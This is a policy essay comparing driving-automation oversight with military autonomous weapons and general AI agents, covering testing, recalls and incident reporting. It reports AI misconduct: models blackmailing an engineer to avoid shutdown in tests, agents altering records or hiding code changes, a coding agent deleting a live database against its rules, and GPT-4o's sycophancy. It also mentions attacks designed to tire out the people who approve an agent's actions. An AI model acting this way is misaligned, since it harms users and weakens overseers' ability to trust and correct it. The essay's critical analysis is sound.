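Pentagon policy now favours speed. Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than fielding imperfect AI. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and give their staff the most advanced commercial models "without delay". It also called for rigorous testing, required AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and ordered new standard test methods for national security AI within 120 days.

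The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, and required a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version.

Reorganisation has moved faster. In July Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for buying unmanned systems (Williams, *Under new management*, 2026). Guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software", which covers software written with AI's help, took effect on September 8 (Harper, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, 2026). On September 30 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' drone efforts together.

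An internal Pentagon memo of November 30 sets a target of October 1, 2027 for the Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating. The command's approved mission includes quickly building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the Defense Secretary can delegate existing authorities, according to the memo. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists no milestones for testing, though the directive would still apply to the weapons.

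Weapons for shooting down drones are on a separate fast track. Hegseth issued a directive in the autumn to shorten the approvals for buying and fielding them, and then issued a corrected version, as Vincent reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026). These weapons deserve particular attention in light of Patriot, because one that guards a base inside the United States will probably detect many harmless aircraft for every hostile drone.

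### The case for commercial speed

People who favour commercial speed argue that roads change slowly, while an enemy studies each new weapon and looks for ways to jam it, deceive it or shoot it down. A weapon that takes five years to certify may arrive with defences against threats that no longer exist. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it would not tolerate "a slow-moving bureaucracy" while the threat changes so quickly, as Vincent reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (2026).

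Ukraine is their main example. A Ukrainian minister said in November 2024 that 96% of the million drones sent to the front that year had been made in Ukraine. Makers close to the fighting can send out new software the same week they learn that Russia has changed its jamming. Ukraine's sea drones cost about $250,000 each and have largely neutralised Russia's Black Sea Fleet, according to the Reuters report on the Navy's boats. Most of these sea drones are remote-controlled, so their success is better evidence for cheap weapons and fast updates than for autonomy.

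Supporters also argue that soldiers die when paperwork delays a working defence against drones, and that accident reports never include those deaths. The directive partly reflects this reasoning. Under it, minimising failures does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets.

We can make the tradeoff explicit with a simple comparison. Suppose a weapon would save s lives a week and a test would delay it by w weeks. The test has a probability p of finding a fault that would otherwise kill L people. Testing first saves lives on balance when

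p × L > s × w.

A single speed for fielding all weapons would be a mistake, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a counter-drone weapon would save two lives a week at the front, and a four-week test has a one in ten chance of finding a fault that would kill 20 people. Waiting for the test would lose eight lives and save two on average, so the commander should field the weapon now. Next to a civilian airport at home, the weapon might save almost nobody in those four weeks, while the fault could bring down an airliner with 150 people on board. Waiting there would save 15 lives on average and lose almost none.

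### The case for testing first

Testing specialists reply that writing software quickly does not mean learning quickly whether it works. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, wants clear criteria and certification before release. The directive meets only part of that demand. It requires approval and assigns an official to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but it sets none itself. Its central standard, "appropriate" human judgment, has no agreed definition.

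Hawley adds that newly automated systems rarely perform as well as promised, and that users should expect a period of debugging in which they discover what the system can really do. Soldiers who first encounter unexpected behavior in combat are debugging the system while using it, as Tesla's customers do, but with live ammunition.

The Pentagon usually fixes a weapon's requirements years ahead and does not test it seriously until the design is nearly finished, when few people have the money or will to change it. Hawley would rather see prototypes reach expert users early and designs change in response. Commercial firms say much the same. The directive also requires proof that a weapon can be reprogrammed quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

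Both sides therefore want frequent changes, but they disagree about whether independent testers and trained operators should examine each one before soldiers rely on it. A sensible rule could treat updates according to what they do, as proposed earlier for cars. A patch that helps a drone's radio resist jamming could go out within days, after automated tests. A change to how the drone recognises targets should wait for tests with crews, because it affects whom the weapon kills.

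### Anthropic, the Pentagon and reliability

In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic disagreed over several matters, including whether the military could use Anthropic's Claude models in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic objected partly because, it argued, current models were not reliable enough to attack targets with nobody in control. Tests of how the models perform in that particular use could help settle the claim, but a model's skill at writing code or planning logistics would be weak evidence either way.

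The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that, after the sale, no company can disable an AI system that personnel depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring reads this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

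The government's concern about reliability is fair, since a weapon that its supplier can switch off during a mission is not dependable. The rule also prevents the silent updates that made Tesla's remedies so hard to evaluate. But it weakens the supplier's ability to quickly restrict a faulty system, which is a useful safeguard. When Waymo learned that its cars could not handle flooded roads, it tightened their operating limits before it had a permanent fix. A weapons supplier that discovers a comparable fault can warn the Pentagon and propose a restriction, but the Pentagon must then agree to it, possibly during a war.

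### Condition by condition

The driving record supports several lessons, each of which depends on conditions that may not exist in a war.

| Condition | Lesson from driving | For weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Operator attention | People stop watching automation that usually works | Transfers |
| Operating limits | Limits in software work better than limits in a manual | Transfers, but weakens under jamming |
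| Regression after updates | A change can break behaviour that nobody meant to alter | Transfers |
| Volume of feedback | A large fleet soon reveals its faults and crash rates | Weakens for mass-produced drones, fails for rarely fired weapons |
| An adversary | A long safe record is a good guide to future performance | Fails |
| Secrecy | Public crash data lets outsiders check a maker's claims | Weakens |
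| Outside regulator | An authority independent of maker and user can force a fix | Fails |
| Liability | Lawsuits expose records and make faults expensive | Mostly fails |

The Army general who asked for help after the 2003 shootdowns described his crews' work as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Unlike drivers, soldiers work for an army that can select them, train them and limit their shifts. But Patriot's crews were at their consoles when they shot down friendly aircraft, and an eye-tracking camera would probably have rated them attentive. They lacked the time, information and training to doubt the software. Monitoring for distraction, the main remedy in cars, would therefore help less with weapons than giving crews better evidence and harder practice.

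Ford limited hands-free driving to mapped highways, while Tesla mostly told drivers where not to use Autopilot. Weapons, too, can be limited by design or by instruction. Some can select and attack targets by themselves but count as semi-autonomous only because policy tells operators to approve each strike, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Anduril, for example, marketed Altius with an operator who supervises and can intervene, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on each target. A change of orders can remove that kind of restriction without changing anything in the machine that a test would detect.

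The limits themselves can be vague, and engineers can't program a limit that the policy doesn't define. Just Security describes a swarm of drones sent to attack a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones search for them one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that a person selected.

The directive lets a weapon that can't finish an engagement as intended either stop or request input from its operator. If the enemy jams the radio link, the weapon can only stop, which means the jamming has defeated it. This gives designers a strong reason to let the weapon continue alone, whereas carmakers have no equally direct reason to remove the human. Ukrainian intelligence says that in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that can reportedly find and attack targets without a link to an operator.

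Weapons may be more exposed to regressions than cars, because software from several companies often has to work together and each company changes its own part. A commercial AI model inside a weapon would add another component that changes, since its maker may release a new version every few months. The remedy, as with Waymo's problems around school buses, is to retest the whole system after every update.

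Missile defense systems get far less feedback from real use than automated cars do. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week, while the Patriot missile system engaged nine ballistic missiles in the whole 2003 Iraq campaign. Even if all nine engagements succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 28%, at 95% confidence. Most of the evidence for such weapons therefore has to come from peacetime tests and simulation, and the people who write the scenarios may overlook the case that matters.

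An army may use thousands of cheap drones in a week, but the data from them is still much worse than the data from cars. A drone that hits its target destroys its own records, a jammed drone may send nothing back, and investigators may be unable to visit the site to find out who died. Developers will learn quickly whether drones reach their targets, but slowly, if at all, whether they hit the right people. If developers update the software using the feedback they have, they will tend to make drones better at reaching targets but worse at hitting the right people.

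Waymo can pool miles from many releases because traffic next month will resemble traffic this month, but a military system faces an enemy who will exploit any weakness he finds as often as possible. A fault that appeared once in 10,000 tests could appear in every engagement the following week, so past reliability is a poor guide to future reliability. This is the strongest argument both for fast updates and for repeating tests against new countermeasures. The directive recognises the need for retesting by treating changes in expected countermeasures as a possible reason for a new review.

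Tesla redacted crash narratives for commercial reasons. An army has a much better reason to hide how its weapons fail, because an enemy would exploit the details, but its secrecy limits outside scrutiny at least as much. The public has only a short summary of the Patriot review, whose full report is still classified, and nothing on the drone boats as detailed as the NTSB's second-by-second account of the Tempe crash. The Pentagon cannot publish everything about its weapons, but it could give cleared experts from outside the programme full access to information about failures, and publish the number of reviews, waivers and serious incidents each year.

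Outside regulators oversee automated cars. NHTSA does not build or drive Teslas, and California's DMV gained nothing from keeping Waymo on the freeways. The Pentagon, by contrast, writes the rules for its weapons, tests them, buys them and uses them. It has far more power over a supplier than NHTSA has over a carmaker, since it can stop buying, as the paused L3Harris contract shows. But it has less reason to use that power when its own leaders have promised a capability by a certain date. Congress and inspectors general can ask questions, but neither has NHTSA's routine power to find a defect and order a remedy. A strong test office is therefore more important for weapons than for cars.

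A lawsuit over a death could make Tesla pay damages and disclose internal records. Weapons makers are much better protected from liability. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), which concerned a Marine pilot who drowned because he could not open his helicopter's escape hatch, the Supreme Court set out the government contractor defence. Under this defence, a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. Separate rules largely prevent service members from suing the government for injuries connected with their service.

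The duty to warn encourages contractors to disclose the dangers they know about, but a company that never looks for dangers has none to disclose. The defence may fit commercial products less well. The Court gave the example of an officer who orders stock helicopters by model number, where the government has not really chosen the design of the hatch. A company that develops a drone on its own initiative and sells it ready-made could therefore be more exposed to liability than a traditional contractor.

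Even that exposure may disappear in combat. After the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, relatives sued the United States and makers of the ship's Aegis air defence system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because the deaths arose from combat. Families of bystanders killed by a faulty autonomous weapon would probably face the same obstacle, so they would have no trial like *Benavides* to find out what the weapon's makers knew.

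## Whether the lessons hold for general AI systems

General AI systems can do many kinds of work. OpenAI's ChatGPT answers questions on almost any subject, and Anthropic's Claude Code writes and runs software. Developers call a system an agent when it takes actions by itself, such as sending emails or deleting files. Companies release these products early, learn from huge numbers of users and update them often, so they fit consumer software culture better than any car. Their faults seldom kill anyone directly, so the comparison with cars is mostly about how faults arise and how long they last.

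### The update that made ChatGPT too agreeable

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how the fault reached users.

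OpenAI trains a model partly by having it write answers, scoring them with several reward signals, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

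OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour before the release.

| Check | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of questions | Generally good | No release test tracked sycophancy |
| A trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version | People may like being flattered |
| Expert testers who talked to the model | Some said it "felt" slightly off | They did not identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style |

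The company had to weigh good measurements against the unease of a few experts. It launched because users had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call". Its safety tests could block a release, but they focused mostly on harm by malicious users.

This closely resembles Waymo's school bus regression, in which an apparent improvement changed behaviour that nobody had meant to change. But ChatGPT's users apparently liked the fault, at least at first, whereas Waymo's passengers had no reason to prefer a car that drove past school buses. Part of what the user trial measured as success was therefore the fault itself, and a larger trial would only have increased confidence in the wrong result.

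Sycophancy is also harder to define than a traffic violation such as failing to stay stopped for a bus, because there is no sharp line between encouragement and flattery. OpenAI's written standard, the Model Spec, already told its models not to be sycophantic, but the company didn't test for sycophancy before releasing the update. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the update clearly went against the Model Spec.

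OpenAI corrected its fault much faster than Waymo did. It saw the problem by Sunday, April 27, and that night changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, compared with eight weeks for the school bus fault. However, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a brief fault could reach a great many of them.

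### Training on the reported case

Waymo's hotfix removed one cause of school bus violations and left others in place. AI developers can make a similar mistake when they train a model on the situations where it misbehaved.

In 2025 Anthropic published tests that put models in fictional dilemmas. Some models took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out of its Claude models.

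The obvious remedy, tried first, was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining the harmful option in dilemmas much like the test. This reduced misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed good reasons for declining, misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and with almost three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

Training on cases like the test made the problem look nearly solved on the test itself, but it did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Anthropic had used this kind of training for a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. In situations unlike its training, however, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. In the summer of 2026, a follow-up from Anthropic described other failures in simulated deployments, including agents that altered records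 or hid a change to code.

A narrow fix does more damage in a general AI system than in a car, because it also makes the test unreliable. If Waymo fixes one cause of school bus violations, the remaining violations still happen on public roads, where a bus camera can record them. If a developer trains a model on cases like those in the test, the model can show almost no misbehaviour on the test and still behave badly elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky for that reason.

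AI developers also have a remedy that none of the car recalls offered. Anthropic's researchers trained Claude on conversations in which it advised people facing ethical dilemmas. This dataset was 28 times smaller and looked little like the test, but it improved the test result just as much and gave the best overall result on an audit. A model can apparently learn a general lesson from one kind of situation and apply it in another. The evidence comes from older models in invented scenarios, and Anthropic was assessing its own product.

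### How an average of 97% hides unreliable cases

Waymo's low crash rate did not show how its cars behaved around school buses, and a model's average score can similarly hide weak spots. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were divided into 136 groups of four close variants.

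The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 85.8%.

These two figures together show how the errors are distributed. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get all 16 answers right with a probability of

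0.97^16 ≈ 61%.

The observed figure is much higher, so the errors must be concentrated in a minority of families that the models repeatedly get wrong. Across all 18 models, visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. A concentrated weakness is easier to find and avoid than a random one, but the model will be much less reliable than its average for anyone whose work falls in the weak area.

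Without tools, people answered the original question in each family correctly 90.8% of the time. The best models therefore did better than the average person on a single try, much as Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers. But in both cases, every copy of the software shares the same errors.

The scores are not otherwise comparable to crash rates. Waymo's rate comes from ordinary trips, but Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one of several models had already got wrong, and dropped those that people found hard, so their scores don't measure performance in everyday use. General AI also has no good equivalent of a mile driven. Failures per conversation would mean little, because one conversation may be about a recipe and the next about a drug dose.

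### People who approve what an agent does

Many AI agents ask the user for approval before they act, which makes the user a supervisor much like the driver of a Level 2 car. Recent experiments suggest that people who approve an agent's actions grow complacent, as drivers do.

The largest experiment is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with an agent that asked permission to run commands. Partway through, the vendor replaced the command in one request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

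Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a separate AI classifier checks each command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught six that it missed, so adding their checks to the classifier's would have raised the total only to 943 (89.6%).

Anthropic used the study to justify making auto mode the default, and it benefits when customers let its agents run for longer. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. The company aimed only to make auto mode at least as safe as an average user clicking through requests, which its own study suggests is a very low standard. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

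An independent experiment also found weak supervision, though less extreme. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry oversaw a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve every action let through 40% of those seven actions. The figure is 32% without one of them, a phone call to confirm a flight, which many people might welcome.

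Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They let through 60% of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of the rules, then usually said yes when asked. Tesla's Autopilot remedy similarly left part of the protection up to the owner.

People also miss faults in finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a faultless task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect.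 The numbers are small, but they suggest that a visible failure makes people alert only briefly.

The main remedy in cars, a camera that checks the driver's eyes, may not help much here. Eye movements, heart measurements and keystroke rate did not reliably distinguish the people who found defects from those who missed them. People who resolved a defect spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed one, probably because they were reading and thinking. A monitor that treated pauses in typing as inattention would therefore tend to warn the people who were resolving defects.

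A person supervising an agent does have one advantage over a driver because, unlike a car at 70 mph, an agent can wait for an answer. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that in 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for manipulative web pages when supervising an agent. They often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, but they noticed less of the rest of the page. In Anthropic's usage data, users approve 97% of requests to run a single command but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. They seem to think more about a few decisions on what the agent will do than about hundreds on how it will do it, so asking them to approve plans may help preserve this scrutiny.

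### How an agent deleted a company's database

In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote in a post quoted by Euronews (2026) that the deletion took nine seconds. Rental businesses temporarily lost access to their bookings and customer records. Crane was monitoring the agent at the time but could do nothing, according to the accountancy body ICAEW.

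Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, gave its own account in Abdelwahab's post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an access token, a kind of digital key, on the user's computer, and the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway offered narrower tokens but conceded that its design made the broad one the easy choice. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used a programming interface that deleted the volume at once. Railway recovered the data and added the same 48-hour delay to that interface.

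The agent had written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. That list is poor evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of almost anything after the event. But the deletion is enough to show that the instruction, like the advice in Tesla's manual about where to use Autopilot, did not work as a barrier.

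Crane argued that he had used the agent as Railway encouraged, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. If so, he did not misuse it. Railway could have expected agents to call its programming interface. It had already built the safeguard that would have prevented the outage, but only for people who used the website.

Nobody investigated the accident the way the NTSB investigated the Tempe crash. The public account comes from the customer and the supplier, who each have an interest in where the blame falls. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident register entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists "significant data loss", whereas Railway says the customer has all its data back.

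### A design domain made of permissions

Ford could confine hands-free BlueCruise to mapped highways because it knew what the system was for. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that developers build agents for flexible use, so nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance. A design domain that listed approved tasks would either leave out most of what people want agents to do or be too vague to enforce.

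A domain based on access is more practical. A developer may not know what an agent will try to do, but can decide which accounts it can open, how much it can spend and which of its actions people can undo. Some of these limits already exist. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

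| Limit on a car | Counterpart for an agent | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Works only on mapped highways | Can open one project and not the whole account | The access token |
| Driver must watch the road | User must watch on email sites | The agent's software, and the user |
| Will not engage in some conditions | Declines high-risk tasks | The model and its filters |
| Slows down where it might be wrong | Deletions take effect after 48 hours | The service that stores the data |

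The token and the delayed deletion are the strongest of these because they work even if the model makes a mistake and the user isn't paying attention. Either would have greatly reduced the harm at PocketOS.

Such limits are hard to build. Agents rely on operating systems' permissions, which were not designed for such fine control, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Yan built a program that used an AI model to sort agents' tools by consequence, so that a user could, for instance, forbid all deletions. In a simulation, it failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and stopped 4% of those it should have allowed. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut the misses to 11% but raised the unnecessary interruptions to 7%, the same tradeoff that Uber and Ford faced.

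Permissions also control only what a system does, not what it says. The sycophantic GPT-4o did harm through conversation, and restricting its permissions could not have stopped it from encouraging bad decisions. For advice, the closest equivalent to a design domain is a set of subjects that the model treats differently, but people can raise those subjects in countless ways.

### What AI companies must report

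A carmaker must report a crash in which its Level 2 system was on and an airbag deployed, even if nobody was hurt. The first laws on reporting AI incidents set a much higher threshold.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The EU AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

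| | US driving automation | SB 53 | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Five days for the more serious crashes | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay" |
| Recipient | NHTSA | Office of Emergency Services | European AI Office |
| Public record | Individual reports, often redacted | Anonymised annual summary, from 2027 | No routine publication of individual reports |

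Neither law would clearly have required a report of either failure described above. GPT-4o's sycophancy predates both reporting duties, but OpenAI would probably not have to report a similar episode unless it could be linked to a death or serious injury. The PocketOS deletion injured nobody and fell far short of a catastrophe. Regulators therefore depend on companies and customers to volunteer reports of the ordinary failures from which NHTSA learned most about Autopilot.

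SB 53 is stricter in one respect than NHTSA's crash-reporting order, which leaves out near misses. SB 53 can require a report even if no harm follows. A developer must report a model that deceives it to evade the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in early December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed with the White House to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know what the auditors will check. Auditors could still examine what outsiders cannot, such as whether a company tests for regressions. But the companies would be hiring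 their own auditors, and Cruise's investigation had the same weakness, since the law firm that conducted it uncovered a great deal but was working for Cruise.

### Who can order a recall

No American agency can order the recall of a general AI model for a defect. Regulators can act on AI inside the products they already oversee, as NHTSA does with cars. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives the state no power to withdraw a model.

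The European Commission comes closest to having NHTSA's power. Since August 2026 it has been able to ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its task will be harder than NHTSA's in one way, because driving past a stopped school bus breaks a specific law, while there is no comparable rule about how much a chatbot may flatter its users.

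OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update on its own judgment. Within days, it published a fuller explanation than most recall filings contain. But no law required it to tell users what had gone wrong, prove that the remedy worked or report later failures. NHTSA's recall query into Waymo depends on records of these things.

### The case for fast central updates

A company that runs a model on its own computers can correct it more easily than a carmaker can repair a car. Two years after Tesla's Autopilot recall, thousands of cars still lacked the remedy. OpenAI moved all of GPT-4o's traffic in ChatGPT back to the earlier version in about a day. Unlike Waymo, which had to write a fix, OpenAI needed no new engineering because it had kept that version.

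A heavy review process could easily make this worse. If every change to a model, including a rollback, needed a month's review, people would have used the sycophantic version for a month instead of five days. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, so reviewing each for a month would have added five months of delays in total. Reviewers might have missed the fault anyway, because the test results they would have relied on looked good.

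This is a strong argument against slow rollbacks, but a weaker one against testing before release. OpenAI could have added a test for sycophancy with little effort, and did so afterwards. Developers also cannot correct a fault until somebody notices it. GPT-4o's flattery was obvious within days, but a model that gave slightly worse medical advice might go unnoticed for months. And a rollback does not undo what people did on the model's advice. The rule suggested earlier for cars, to restrict quickly and expand more slowly, would therefore suit models too.

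The record of automated driving is a poorer guide to rare disasters. NHTSA could study hundreds of Autopilot crashes before reaching a conclusion because each was limited in scale. A regulator cannot wait for as many of the incidents that SB 53 calls catastrophic. Some AI failures will also result from deliberate attacks. The Singapore Consensus describes work at Google DeepMind on attacks designed to tire out the people who approve an agent's actions, or to show them harmless-looking summaries. Soldiers face opponents who would try such things, but drivers rarely do.

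Fast correction also depends on the company keeping control of the model. Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and run a copy. One advantage is that a hospital can test one version thoroughly and keep using it without an overnight update changing how it behaves. But the developer can't take the copies back. The Marketing AI Institute reported the commentator Paul Roetzer's remark about the GPT-4o episode: "If this was an open source model, you can't roll these things back."

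Car recalls work partly because every car has an identification number and a registered owner. Downloaded model weights have neither, and people can copy them freely and strip out their safeguards. The developer can publish a better version but can't make anyone install it. The European Commission could order a company to stop distributing a model, but existing copies would keep running. Developers who plan to release weights therefore have the strongest reason to test thoroughly first, because they can't reliably correct what they miss.
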